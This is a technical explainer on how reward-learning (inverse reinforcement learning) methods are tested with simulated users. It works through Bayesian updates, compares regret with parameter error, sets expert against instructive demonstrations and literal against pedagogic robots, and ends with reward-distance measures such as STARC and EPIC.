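# Evaluating reward learning from demonstrations across a population of simulated users

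## How a reward-learning method is tested on simulated users

Reward learning from demonstrations, also called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action, and searches for behaviour with a high total score. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They intended it for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what a natural system is optimising.

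Reward-learning methods are hard to test on real people because researchers cannot observe a person's reward function directly. Researchers therefore use simulated users, which are programs whose reward functions the experimenter has chosen. The experimenter records a program's actions, gives the record to the learning method, and compares the reward function it infers with the true one. Repeating this across a population of simulated users gives an average score.

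### From behaviour back to weights

These tests usually model the task as a Markov decision process, which unfolds in steps. At each step the world is in some state, the user picks an action, and fixed probabilities govern which state comes next. In a maze, the state is the cell where the traveller stands, and the actions might be moving in one of four directions or waiting. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration records the states in one run and the actions the user took in them.

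Most experiments write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state and action:

r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θₙφₙ(s, a)

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022), for example, uses grid worlds in which the features mark the colour of each cell. The reward parameters, θ, are weights that express how much a user likes or dislikes each colour. The learner knows the features and has to find θ.

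Behaviour alone does not determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every policy optimal, and doubling all the weights does not change the best route. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) still describes the problem as fundamentally ill-posed, because demonstrations in one fixed environment leave some directions of the reward undetermined, no matter how many the learner collects. One response is to infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) did this by combining prior knowledge with evidence from the expert's actions.

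That calculation needs two ingredients. The first is a prior, P(θ), the learner's probability distribution over reward parameters before any demonstration arrives. The second is an assumed human model, a rule that gives the probability of a demonstration for each possible θ. By far the most common rule describes a Boltzmann-rational user, who picks actions with probability

π(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b; θ))

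Here Q(s, a; θ) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and the sum runs over all available actions b. Papers differ on how the user continues. Some assume the user acts optimally afterwards, while Ghosal and colleagues assume the user stays just as noisy. When the rationality coefficient β is 0, the user chooses at random, and in the limit as β goes to infinity, the user always takes the best action. In between, the user makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

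The probability of a whole demonstration ξ, given the way the environment responded, is the product of these action probabilities over its steps. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the distribution over θ after the demonstration:

P(θ | ξ) = P(ξ | θ) P(θ) / Σ_θ′ P(ξ | θ′) P(θ′)

The denominator adds up the same product over every candidate θ′, so that the probabilities sum to one.

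### An update worked by hand

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the inference with a toy task in which a paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The user makes a couple of items while a robot watches, and then the robot makes a large batch alone.

A cut-down version shows the arithmetic. Let the user choose between two actions, making two paperclips or making two staples. Let θ be either 0.75 (a paperclip person) or 0.25 (a staple person), with prior probability one half each, and let β = 1. For the paperclip person, two paperclips are worth 1.5 and two staples 0.5, so the probability of making paperclips is e^1.5 / (e^1.5 + e^0.5), or about 0.73. For the staple person it is about 0.27. Now the user makes two paperclips. Bayes' rule gives

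P(θ = 0.75 | paperclips) = (0.73 × 0.5) / (0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.73

A second pair of paperclips would raise the posterior to 0.88. If the learner had assumed β = 5, the first pair alone would have raised it to 0.993, and with β = 0 it would have stayed at one half. The more reliable the learner assumes the user to be, the more it updates on the same action.

The robot then makes a batch of 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no further chance to learn does best by maximising reward for the mean θ of its posterior. After one demonstration of paperclips, that mean is about 0.62. The expected value of 90 paperclips is then 55.4, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes paperclips. A paperclip person values that batch at 67.5, the highest value they could get from any of the three. A staple person who happened to pick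 the wrong action in the demonstration values it at only 22.5, but would have valued 90 staples at 67.5.

The shortfall of 45 is the regret: the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. In symbols, write V(π; θ) for the expected total reward of policy π under the true parameters θ, and θ̂ for the learner's estimate. Then

regret = V(best policy for θ; θ) − V(best policy for θ̂; θ)

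Parameter error, the simpler measure, is the distance ‖θ̂ − θ‖ between the inferred and true parameters. It is 0.13 for the paperclip person above and 0.37 for the staple person.

The paperclip person's case shows that the two measures can disagree, since the estimate is off by 0.13 but the regret is zero. Abbeel and Ng (2004) use this difference in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy performs close to the expert's as judged by that unknown reward. Parameter error has the opposite fault, because it counts differences that change no decision. Papers correct for this in various ways. Villin and colleagues, for instance, first add the constant that brings the two reward vectors closest together.

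### The evaluation loop

A full test combines these pieces, as in a recent maze experiment by Villin and colleagues. They asked in which mazes a learner should request expert demonstrations if demonstrations are hard to obtain.

The experimenter first draws the true reward parameters. In their mazes, which have 49 states and three goals, Villin and colleagues drew the reward at each goal uniformly between 0 and 1. Other experimenters spread their users out on purpose. To test *CRED* (2026), which learns from choices between robot trajectories instead of demonstrations, the experimenters drew 1,000 random weight vectors, grouped them into clusters and kept the 10 cluster centres as users. The choice of users affects the final score, which is an average over them.

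Next the computer samples demonstrations from a demonstrator model, which specifies how a user with those parameters would behave. In the maze study, this model is a noisy-optimal policy, which mostly heads for the valuable goals but acts with some randomness. It supplies one trajectory per request. The learner receives the trajectory and the features, but never θ. It also receives the correct noise level, which makes its task easier. The learner estimates θ from the trajectories so far, and a planner computes the best policy for that estimate in each maze.

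The experimenter uses the true parameters only at this point, to compute the loss. Villin and colleagues recorded the parameter error and the highest regret across the 100 mazes. They repeated the procedure over 20 randomly seeded runs and reported means with standard errors. Averaged over the runs, a learner that chose its own mazes reached the same regret after 20 trajectories as a learner that cycled through all the mazes reached after 100.

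Written out, the quantity that such a test estimates is a double expectation:

average loss = E_θ [ E_ξ|θ [ L(θ, θ̂(ξ)) ] ]

The outer expectation is over users, whose θ is drawn from the population. The inner expectation is over the demonstrations a user with that θ could give, since a noisy user may act differently each time. L is the regret, the parameter error or some other loss. In practice, the experimenter draws N users, runs the loop for each, and averages the N losses.

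The average regret in the office-supplies task can be calculated by hand. With no demonstration, the robot makes 50 of each item and every user has a regret of 17.5. After one demonstration, 73% of users have a regret of 0 and 27% have a regret of 45, for an average of 12.1. After two, some users have given contradictory demonstrations, so the robot makes 50 of each item for them, and the average falls to 10.1. Although the average improves with each demonstration, no user has a regret of 12.1, and the first demonstration leaves more than a quarter of users far worse off than they were with no learning.

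Some studies score the whole posterior instead of a single estimate. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses the log loss, E[−log P(θ | ξ)], where, as before, θ is the true value and the expectation is over both users and demonstrations. The loss is low when the learner gives the true value high probability. The paper's small test problems have 64 possible reward vectors, so a learner that gives them all equal probability scores ln 64, about 4.16, and any learner with a higher loss does worse than this uniform guess.

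The population, which is the distribution from which the experimenter draws users, can differ from the prior, which is the distribution the learner starts from. Similarly, the demonstrator model, which determines how the simulated user acts, can differ from the human model that the learner assumes. When the two distributions match and the two models match, the test is well-specified and a Bayesian learner's confidence is calibrated by construction. In the example, the learner assigns 73% probability to its top candidate and is correct for 73% of users. If those users acted at random instead, the learner would still assign 73% to its top candidate but would be correct half the time.

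### Why researchers simulate

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for simulating users, although they say that recruiting people would be ideal. First, an experimenter who wants to know how a particular irrationality, such as short-sightedness, affects the inference cannot assign it to a volunteer. Second, people have a mixture of irrationalities, some of which nobody has yet described. With a simulated user, the experimenter can program exactly one irrationality and set its strength.

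Researchers also use simulated users because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so they can't check a learner's answer against it. An experimenter could ask volunteers for examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each one, but those reward functions would themselves be inferred from what people say they want or from other things they do. The inference would rest on assumptions about how speech and action depart from what people want. If those assumptions were wrong, the experimenter would score the learner against wrong answers and have no way of noticing. Ghosal and colleagues describe a partial solution, a calibration phase in which a person receives a known reward function and gives feedback as if it were their own. This measures how reliably the person pursues an assigned goal, but it can't show whether a learner has found the goals that people bring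 with them.

Each robot demonstration also requires a skilled human operator, as Villin and colleagues point out. Their comparison used up to 100 trajectories in each of 20 runs, or up to 2,000 demonstrations for a single method.

### Simulated feedback in MAVRL

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, ICML 2026) describes a method that infers one reward function from four kinds of feedback at once: demonstrations, comparisons between pairs of trajectories, ratings, and stop signals. The tests simulate all four. The simulated demonstrator follows a Boltzmann-rational policy based on the optimal action values under the true reward, with β set to 10 in three grid worlds and 5 in three standard control tasks, one of which is landing a simulated spacecraft. The learner gets one demonstration in each grid world and 32 in the landing task, and it assumes that the human follows the same Boltzmann formula.

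Baur and colleagues score the inferred reward by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's return under the true reward. Random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained directly on the true reward scores 100, so a higher score means lower regret. Each environment has only one true reward function, so averaging over 10 runs accounts for randomness in the demonstrations and training, but not for variation across users. The MAVRL tests use a simulated demonstrator, as the population tests do, but no population of rewards.

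Baur and colleagues also tested a deliberate mismatch between the simulated user and the learner's model of that user. They generated demonstrations with β = 0.1, which is close to random, while the learner still assumed β = 10. With demonstrations as the only feedback, the score fell from 80.4 to 15.0 in one grid world and from 95.0 to 9.9 in another. It barely changed in the third, where it was already poor. Adding the other three kinds of feedback only partly restored performance, with scores of 38 and 50 in the first two worlds, where the same learner had scored 100 with sound demonstrations. With ten runs, the standard errors on these figures are 10 points or more, but the drops are much larger than that. The corrupted user in this test is still Boltzmann-rational, with a different coefficient. Baur and colleagues list feedback from real people, with its systematic biases and inconsistencies,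 as future work.

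## Expert and instructive demonstrations compared over 500 sampled rewards

The MAVRL tests used one true reward function in each environment. In an earlier experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew 500 reward functions at random to compare two ways of demonstrating. An expert user maximises reward during the demonstration, as if no robot were watching, while an instructive user is willing to give up some reward to teach the robot more. The same paper uses the office-supplies task to prove that an expert demonstration is not always the best one for a robot that runs IRL. The experiment measures how much the choice of demonstration matters on average in a larger task.

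### The task and the learner

The user steers a robot around a grid by remote control for the first half of the time steps, starting in the middle of the map. The experimenters then put the robot in a random cell, from which it acts alone for the second half. Because it could start anywhere, the robot has to learn more about the map than the location of the best cell.

The reward depends on 3 or 10 radial features. Each feature peaks at a fixed centre, which the robot is given, and fades with distance. A positive weight raises the reward near the centre, and a negative weight lowers it. The prior for each weight is uniform between −1 and 1.

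The robot learns by maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. This method applies the Boltzmann formula to whole trajectories instead of single actions:

P(τ | θ) ∝ exp(β θ·φ(τ))

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature counts, the total of each feature over the cells that trajectory τ visits, and β is the rationality coefficient, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as λ. The robot fits the weights θ to a demonstration by gradient ascent on the demonstration's log-probability. The gradient is β times the difference between the demonstrated counts and the average counts that θ predicts, so the robot stops when the two match.

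An instructive user can exploit this. Let φ_θ be the average feature counts that the robot would expect from someone with the true weights θ. The user picks the trajectory

τ = argmax [ θ·φ(τ) − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖² ]

The first term is the reward the user collects while demonstrating. The second penalises showing the robot counts that would lead it to the wrong weights. When η is 0, the formula gives the expert's demonstration, and a larger η puts more weight on teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set η by cross-validation beforehand. They would have preferred to penalise the robot's later regret directly, but that takes too long to compute, so they used the squared distance.

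To see what the penalty does, suppose the user has ten steps to divide between hill A, worth 1 per step, and hill B, worth 0.8, with no travel time between them. The expert spends all ten steps on A and collects 10. With β = 1, the robot would expect someone with these weights to average about 5.5 steps on A and 4.5 on B. If η = 0.1, the penalty cuts the expert's score to about 5.95. Spending six steps on A and four on B collects only 9.2 but scores 9.15, the best of any split.

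The robot infers very different rewards from the two demonstrations. The expert's ten steps on A fit best if A is worth as much as possible and B as little as possible, so the robot infers weights of 1 and −1. The instructive user's split of six steps on A and four on B implies that A is worth 0.41 more than B, when the true gap is 0.2. If the robot is then placed on B, with ten steps left and A five steps away, staying is worth 8 to the user and moving is worth 5. The robot that watched the expert leaves because it takes B to be worth −1, for a regret of 3. The robot that watched the instructive user stays, if it takes A to be worth 1.

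Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the same pattern on one of their maps. The expert walks straight to the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns where that reward is but little else. The instructive user visits both areas of high reward.

### Testing each reward twice

The experiment tested each of the two kinds of user with each of the two numbers of features. Each of the four conditions used 500 sampled reward vectors, and the expert and the instructive user demonstrated for the same vectors.

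This pairing matters because some rewards are harder to teach than others. A map with one tall hill is easy for either user, whereas several hills of similar height in different corners are hard to show in one walk. If each kind of user had its own 500 rewards, one group might draw more of the easy ones, and its average would look better for no other reason. With paired rewards, the experimenters can subtract one loss from the other for each vector, and the difficulty that both users share drops out. The variance of the average difference is

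(σ_E² + σ_I² − 2ρ σ_E σ_I) / N

where σ_E and σ_I are the spreads of the expert's and the instructive user's losses, ρ is the correlation between them and N is the number of rewards. Separate groups would have ρ = 0. If the spreads are equal and ρ = 0.8, pairing cuts the variance to a fifth. It helps less where one of the users hardly ever fails, because there is then little shared difficulty to remove.

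Hadfield-Menell and colleagues scored the robot in three ways. Regret was the main measure. The second was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They applied it to the trajectories that the true and inferred weights predict. The third was the distance between the true and inferred rewards. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, his doctoral thesis, gives the mean scores:

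| Measure (lower is better) | Expert, 3 features | Instructive, 3 features | Expert, 10 features | Instructive, 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| KL divergence | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Reward distance | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive user did better on every measure, with F above 962 and p below 0.0001 each time. F compares the variation explained by the type of user with the remaining variation. With 500 pairs, even a modest difference can produce a large F if it is consistent, so the sizes of the differences in the table are more informative. With 3 features, regret was 98% lower with instructive demonstrations than with expert ones. With 10 features, regret was 73% lower but reward distance was only 13% lower, so the robot acted much better even though its learned reward function was numerically almost as wrong.

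The three measures agreed poorly. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when several scores track the same thing, was 0.47, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed each measure separately. On KL divergence and reward distance, the instructive user's advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. They interpret this as evidence that three weights are easier to teach than ten.

### How much optimality the robot should expect

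A follow-up experiment varied the β that the robot assumes, while the user went on teaching. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value.

The two hills show why. When β is near zero, the robot expects five steps on each hill whatever the weights are, so it learns nothing from any demonstration. When β is 100, it expects nearly all ten steps on A whether A is worth 0.1 more than B or 2 more, so the user can show which hill is better but not by how much. When β is 1, it expects 5.5 steps on A for a gap of 0.2, 7.3 for a gap of 1 and 8.8 for a gap of 2, so the user can show the size of the gap by choosing how many steps to spend on A.

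This gives designers a reason to assume some noise even when the user makes no mistakes, but only if the user knows which β the robot assumes and adjusts to it.

### What the simulated teacher knows

The instructive user in this experiment knows its exact weights, the features, the robot's learning algorithm and the noise level the algorithm assumes. It can compute φ_θ from these. The results therefore show how much a well-informed teacher can gain, averaged over rewards drawn uniformly from the robot's prior.

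Part of that gain arises because maximum-entropy IRL expects a user who sometimes takes second-best trajectories, and an expert never does. In the two-hill case, the robot wrongly infers that B is a pit because the user it assumes would sometimes have visited B. The instructive user aims for the feature counts of that assumed user, so its demonstrations correct for the robot's wrong assumption about users as well as conveying more information. A third simulated user, who drew trajectories at random from the maximum-entropy distribution, would have separated the two effects.

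A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reasonably asked whether the result might arise because the robot sees only one trajectory. An expert who demonstrated from several starting cells would climb different hills, and the robot would learn about more of the map without any deliberate teaching. The regret measure also covers only the robot's half of the game, so it omits the reward that the instructive user gives up while demonstrating. In the two-hill case that loss is small, 0.8 out of 10, but it should be included in any judgement of whether a user would want to teach.

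### Whether real users teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues went further than the simulation, writing that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations "optimized for fast learning" instead of ones that maximise reward. They reasoned that the user benefits when the robot learns, so a user who understands the robot will teach it. Another reviewer objected that the paper had no experiment with real data and so could not show that the approach works in practice.

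*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) reports an experiment in which 60 people recruited online moved to one of three goals on a grid. Half only had to reach the goal, while the others earned a bonus if a partner who watched their moves could work out where it was. For two of the goals, the experimenters counted how often people took the path that best ruled out the other goals. People who were showing the goal to a partner took that path in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

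A second experiment with another 60 people used coloured tiles that were either safe or deducted points. People who were showing how to do the task walked over several safe colours and often doubled back, revisiting 1.38 states on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were simply doing it. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards better from the showing demonstrations, although it was not designed to learn from teachers.

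So people can teach by demonstration, and an ordinary learner benefits. But these people were told to teach, were offered a bonus for it, and believed their pupil was a person. Teaching also didn't measurably reduce their reward, since crossing safe tiles lost no points and both groups won about the same number. The experiments don't show whether people would sacrifice reward to teach a robot, as the simulated instructive user does.

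Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, ran two experiments with 30 and 36 novices and found that they struggled to give robots effective demonstrations. A teacher can't see what the robot has learned and has to guess from the few attempts it makes. Feedback and guidance designed to address this problem raised teaching efficiency by roughly 169–180% over unguided teaching. The robots learned how to move, not a reward function, but users face the same difficulty when teaching either. The prediction about experienced users is more plausible if their experience includes seeing what the robot got wrong.

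### When the robot misjudges the user

If some users teach and others don't, a designer has to decide which kind the robot should assume. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare the two possible mistakes. They call a human literal if they simply pursue reward, with some noise, and pedagogic if they choose demonstrations to inform a literal robot. A literal robot assumes a literal human, and a pedagogic robot assumes a pedagogic one. Write H₀ and R₀ for the literal pair, H₁ and R₁ for the pedagogic pair, and U for the payoff they share. Then

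U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best reply to H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as H₀ does, and the third because R₀ is the best reply to H₀. The 2016 grid experiment measured the difference in the second inequality, since it held a literal robot fixed and changed the user. The ranking also implies that mistaking a teacher for a literal user is never worse than mistaking a literal user for a teacher.

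Milli and Dragan then ran both robots on the human demonstrations from the tile experiment, where the robot has to identify the right reward function out of eight. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The proof also predicts that the pedagogic robot should do better than the literal robot when people teach. It did with teachers simulated from Milli and Dragan's model. With real people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

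Variation between people explains part of this reversal. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also simulated users who mix the two styles from one action to the next. The pedagogic robot scored 97% when every user had the half-and-half mixture that best fits the whole group, but 90% when each user had the mixture that best fits an individual real person. Giving every simulated user the average style therefore overstated the robot's reliability. Even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still beat the literal one in simulation, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways the mixtures don't capture.

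When Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot the mixed model, which predicted the demonstrations far better, it inferred rewards no more accurately. They show how this can happen with a small example in which two models assign probabilities to nine observations, each produced by one of two hidden causes. One model assigns the observations four times the probability that the other does, but after applying Bayes' rule, it assigns the true causes a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the worse predictor. Fitting a simulated user closely to human behaviour therefore does not guarantee better inference about what people want.

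Hadfield-Menell's thesis contains a similar warning for a different setting, where a robot helps a person who is still learning which option is best. If the person uses actions purely as a code, the pair can learn optimally, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions by the wrong rule.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic robot by pointing out that a literal robot can be impossible to correct in a single step, however rational it assumes the user to be. In their example, a person and a robot build one of two block shapes. At one stage, the first shape needs a block at the side, while the second allows a block at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the first shape probability b, a block at the side can raise that to at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.2, the probability rises only to one third,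 so the robot builds the wrong shape, and no move by the person can stop it. A pedagogic robot would recognise the side block as a deliberate signal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this responsiveness gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. Their evidence is a proof and a simulated building task, whereas Milli and Dragan's data come from people. The limit they describe also applies to a single action, but in the tile experiment people could cross the same safe tiles repeatedly, which let even a literal robot accumulate evidence.

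## What counts as recovering the reward

In the 2016 grid experiment, three measures of success agreed poorly, although all favoured the same kind of demonstration. In other experiments, the measures may not share a favourite. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed how researchers in human–robot interaction score reward learning on simulated users. They argue that both usual kinds of score can be poor indicators of how well the robot will behave.

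### The measures in use

In their setting, the reward applies to a whole trajectory: R(τ; θ) = θ·φ(τ). A planner takes a set of weights and returns the best trajectory for them. Let τ* be its trajectory for the user's true weights θ, and τ̂ its trajectory for the estimate θ̂. Reward-based measures value τ̂ by the true weights:

returned reward = R(τ̂; θ)

relative reward = R(τ̂; θ) / R(τ*; θ)

absolute regret = R(τ*; θ) − R(τ̂; θ)

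relative regret = 1 − relative reward

Absolute regret is the regret used in the earlier sections. Relative reward is a fraction with a maximum of 1. Experimenters invert the fraction when all rewards are negative. When a task has both positive and negative rewards, they must rescale the rewards before computing the fraction.

Parameter-based measures compare the weights directly, without running the planner:

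cosine alignment = θ̂·θ / (‖θ̂‖ ‖θ‖)

mean squared error = (1/n) Σᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)²

Cosine alignment is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores their lengths, whereas mean squared error penalises an estimate with every weight doubled, even though the best trajectory stays the same.

A smaller group of predictive measures doesn't require the true weights. The experimenter asks the user to choose between pairs of trajectories and checks how well the learned distribution over weights predicts the answers. Prediction accuracy is the share of choices the learner predicts correctly, while log-likelihood also accounts for the probability the learner assigned to the user's choices. Both work with real people as well as simulated users. However, Wilde and Alonso-Mora call these measures indirect and note that they depend on the validation set.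 If every pair contains one obviously bad trajectory, even a crude estimate will predict well.

### Two estimates in two scenes

A path-planning example shows how the two main kinds of measure can give different results. A robot drives at constant speed to a goal along smooth curves, and the planner chooses how tightly it turns. The features are path length and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, and both lower a path's reward. The user's true weights are [0.5, 0.5], estimate A is [0.4, 0.6], and estimate B is [0.6, 0.4].

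The estimates err by the same amount in opposite directions, so each has a cosine alignment of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01. The paths they produce are not equally good:

| Weights given to the planner | Reward, scene 1 | Regret, scene 1 | Reward, scene 2 | Regret, scene 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| Estimate A | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| Estimate B | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

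In scene 1, B has more than six times the regret of A. In scene 2, where the goal is in a different place, B is perfect and A is not. An experimenter who measured regret only in scene 1 would choose A, even though it does worse in scene 2. An experimenter who measured only alignment would rate A and B equally.

The planner causes this, because for a fixed user the reward collected can stay flat and then jump as the estimate moves away from the truth. When a robot plans a path around an obstacle, for example, a wide range of weights gives the same tight curve, until the weight on path length is high enough to send the robot round the other side. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, had already seen this in a driving simulator. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and found that the errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in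 the cost of the resulting paths clustered at a few values, even though the car could steer and accelerate continuously.

### How bad it can get

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that worst-case regret has no upper limit for any alignment below 1 or any mean squared error above zero.

For example, suppose the planner uses estimate B to choose between two trajectories. The first scores 10 lower than the second on feature 1 and 11 higher on feature 2. Under the true weights, the first is better by 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 11 = 0.5. Under B, it is worse by 1.6, because 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 11 = −1.6. The planner therefore picks the second, for a regret of 0.5. If both gaps were a thousand times larger, the planner would make the same choice and the alignment would still be 0.98, but the regret would be 500. Gaps like these exist for any two weight vectors that point in different directions.

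The theorem depends on features that can differ without limit. If the features of τ* and τ̂ are never further apart than some distance D, then

regret ≤ ‖θ − θ̂‖ × D

This holds because the planner ranks τ̂ highest under the estimated weights, so any true advantage of τ* must come from the difference between the two sets of weights. An alignment of 0.98 puts two unit vectors 0.2 apart, which allows a regret of up to a fifth of D. Raising the alignment to 0.995 only halves that limit. D is finite in a real room or on a real road, so good alignment does limit regret, though perhaps not enough to be useful.

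The second theorem shows that, however high the relative reward is in a training scene, it can be arbitrarily close to zero in some test scenes. For example, suppose a robot carries dishes around a kitchen, with path length and collision risk as its features. If the training kitchen is empty, the shortest path is also the safest, so a learner that puts no weight on risk gets a perfect score. In a cluttered kitchen, the same robot will choose a path of length 10 with a risk of 1,000 over a path of length 11 with no risk. For a user who gives both features a weight of 0.5, the paths have costs of 505 and 5.5, so the relative reward is about 0.01. The training score could not predict this choice because the empty kitchen required no trade-off between length and risk.

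### How often it happens

To test whether these failures arise outside constructed examples, Wilde and Alonso-Mora ran simulations in three tasks. The first was the path-planning task with closeness to people as a third feature, and the second was a driving simulator. The third was a robot arm serving drinks, with trajectories that Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues had generated on a real robot for *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021).

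For each task, they drew 100 weight vectors uniformly between 0 and 1 and picked users from these. They then treated all 100 vectors as estimates that a learner might have produced, without running a learning algorithm, and calculated the alignment and relative reward of each. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 combinations of user and scene. The table gives the mean Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect rising straight line and 0 for no linear relationship, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

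| Task | Features | Alignment and relative reward | Relative reward in training and in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 3 | 0.41 (−0.30 to 0.96) | 0.44 (−0.50 to 0.97) |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 (−0.39 to 0.96) | 0.48 (−0.57 to 0.90) |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 (−0.06 to 0.87) | 0.80 (−0.21 to 1.00) |

On average, alignment was only weakly related to reward in all three tasks, but the relationship varied widely across users and scenes. For some, it was nearly linear. Some scenes were so easy that most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 came close to the best possible reward. In others, an alignment of about 0.95 corresponded to a relative reward below 0.25, with rewards normalised separately for each plot.

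Training reward predicted test reward well only in the drinks task. But in the driving task, the Spearman coefficient, which compares rankings instead of amounts, averaged 0.76. The best estimates in one driving scene therefore tended to be among the best in another. This is somewhat reassuring for an experimenter who only wants to know which of two methods is better.

The main reason for caution about these numbers is that the estimates were random. Many of the 100 vectors were far from the user's, whereas a learner that has seen plenty of demonstrations should produce estimates close to the truth, and the correlation among those could be higher or lower. Wilde and Alonso-Mora also note that they did not work out which kinds of features make the problem worse or would allow a tighter bound, did not study how far it affects published results, and used relatively simple planning tasks. Their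 main suggestion is to measure reward in several test scenes, perhaps chosen adversarially, since good results in randomly chosen scenes put no limit on the error in the next one.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Parameter error is even less reliable when the learner can assign a separate reward to every state or move, because many such reward functions produce the same behaviour. The set of all rewards that fit the feedback equally well is usually called the *feasible set* (*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2025).

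*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a proof that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by some mix of three changes. These include multiplying the reward by a positive number and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, a reward of 1 in each is equivalent to 2 in one and 0 in the other.

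The remaining change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives each state a potential Φ and adds the change in potential to the reward for every move:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose a corridor has three cells. Each move has a reward of −1, and entering cell 3 adds 10 and ends the walk. The rewards for moving from 1 to 2, from 2 back to 1, and from 2 to 3 are −1, −1 and 9. With γ = 1, giving cell 2 a potential of 20 changes them to 19, −21 and −11. Walking straight from cell 1 to cell 3 earns 8 under both reward functions, and doubling back once earns 6 under both. As long as every walk has to end in cell 3, the two functions agree on every choice. Yet their cosine alignment is −0.35, which seems to show that the learner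 got the user's wishes backwards.

Plain distance can also make very different reward functions look similar. Skalse and colleagues point out that multiplying a reward function and its exact opposite by a small enough number brings them arbitrarily close together, although they still rank policies in opposite orders. Cosine alignment avoids this error but not the one caused by shaping, as the corridor shows. Shaping is less of a problem in tests like those of Wilde and Alonso-Mora, because a handful of fixed features usually can't express a shaping term.

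### Distances that allow for ambiguity

Regret ignores all of these harmless differences, but it also ignores some that matter in other situations. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learner has inferred that C is better than B. As long as the robot can reach A, it goes there and has no regret. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Regret also depends on the quality of the training, so a correct reward scores badly if the algorithm fails to find a good policy for it. *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues) raises a similar objection.

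The alternative that Gleave and colleagues propose, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions without training a policy. It first puts each into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random. If shaping lowers the reward for one move out of s, it lowers the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the change. The term for s′ works similarly, so rewards that differ only by shaping are at zero distance. The second step calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of moves and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exact opposites.

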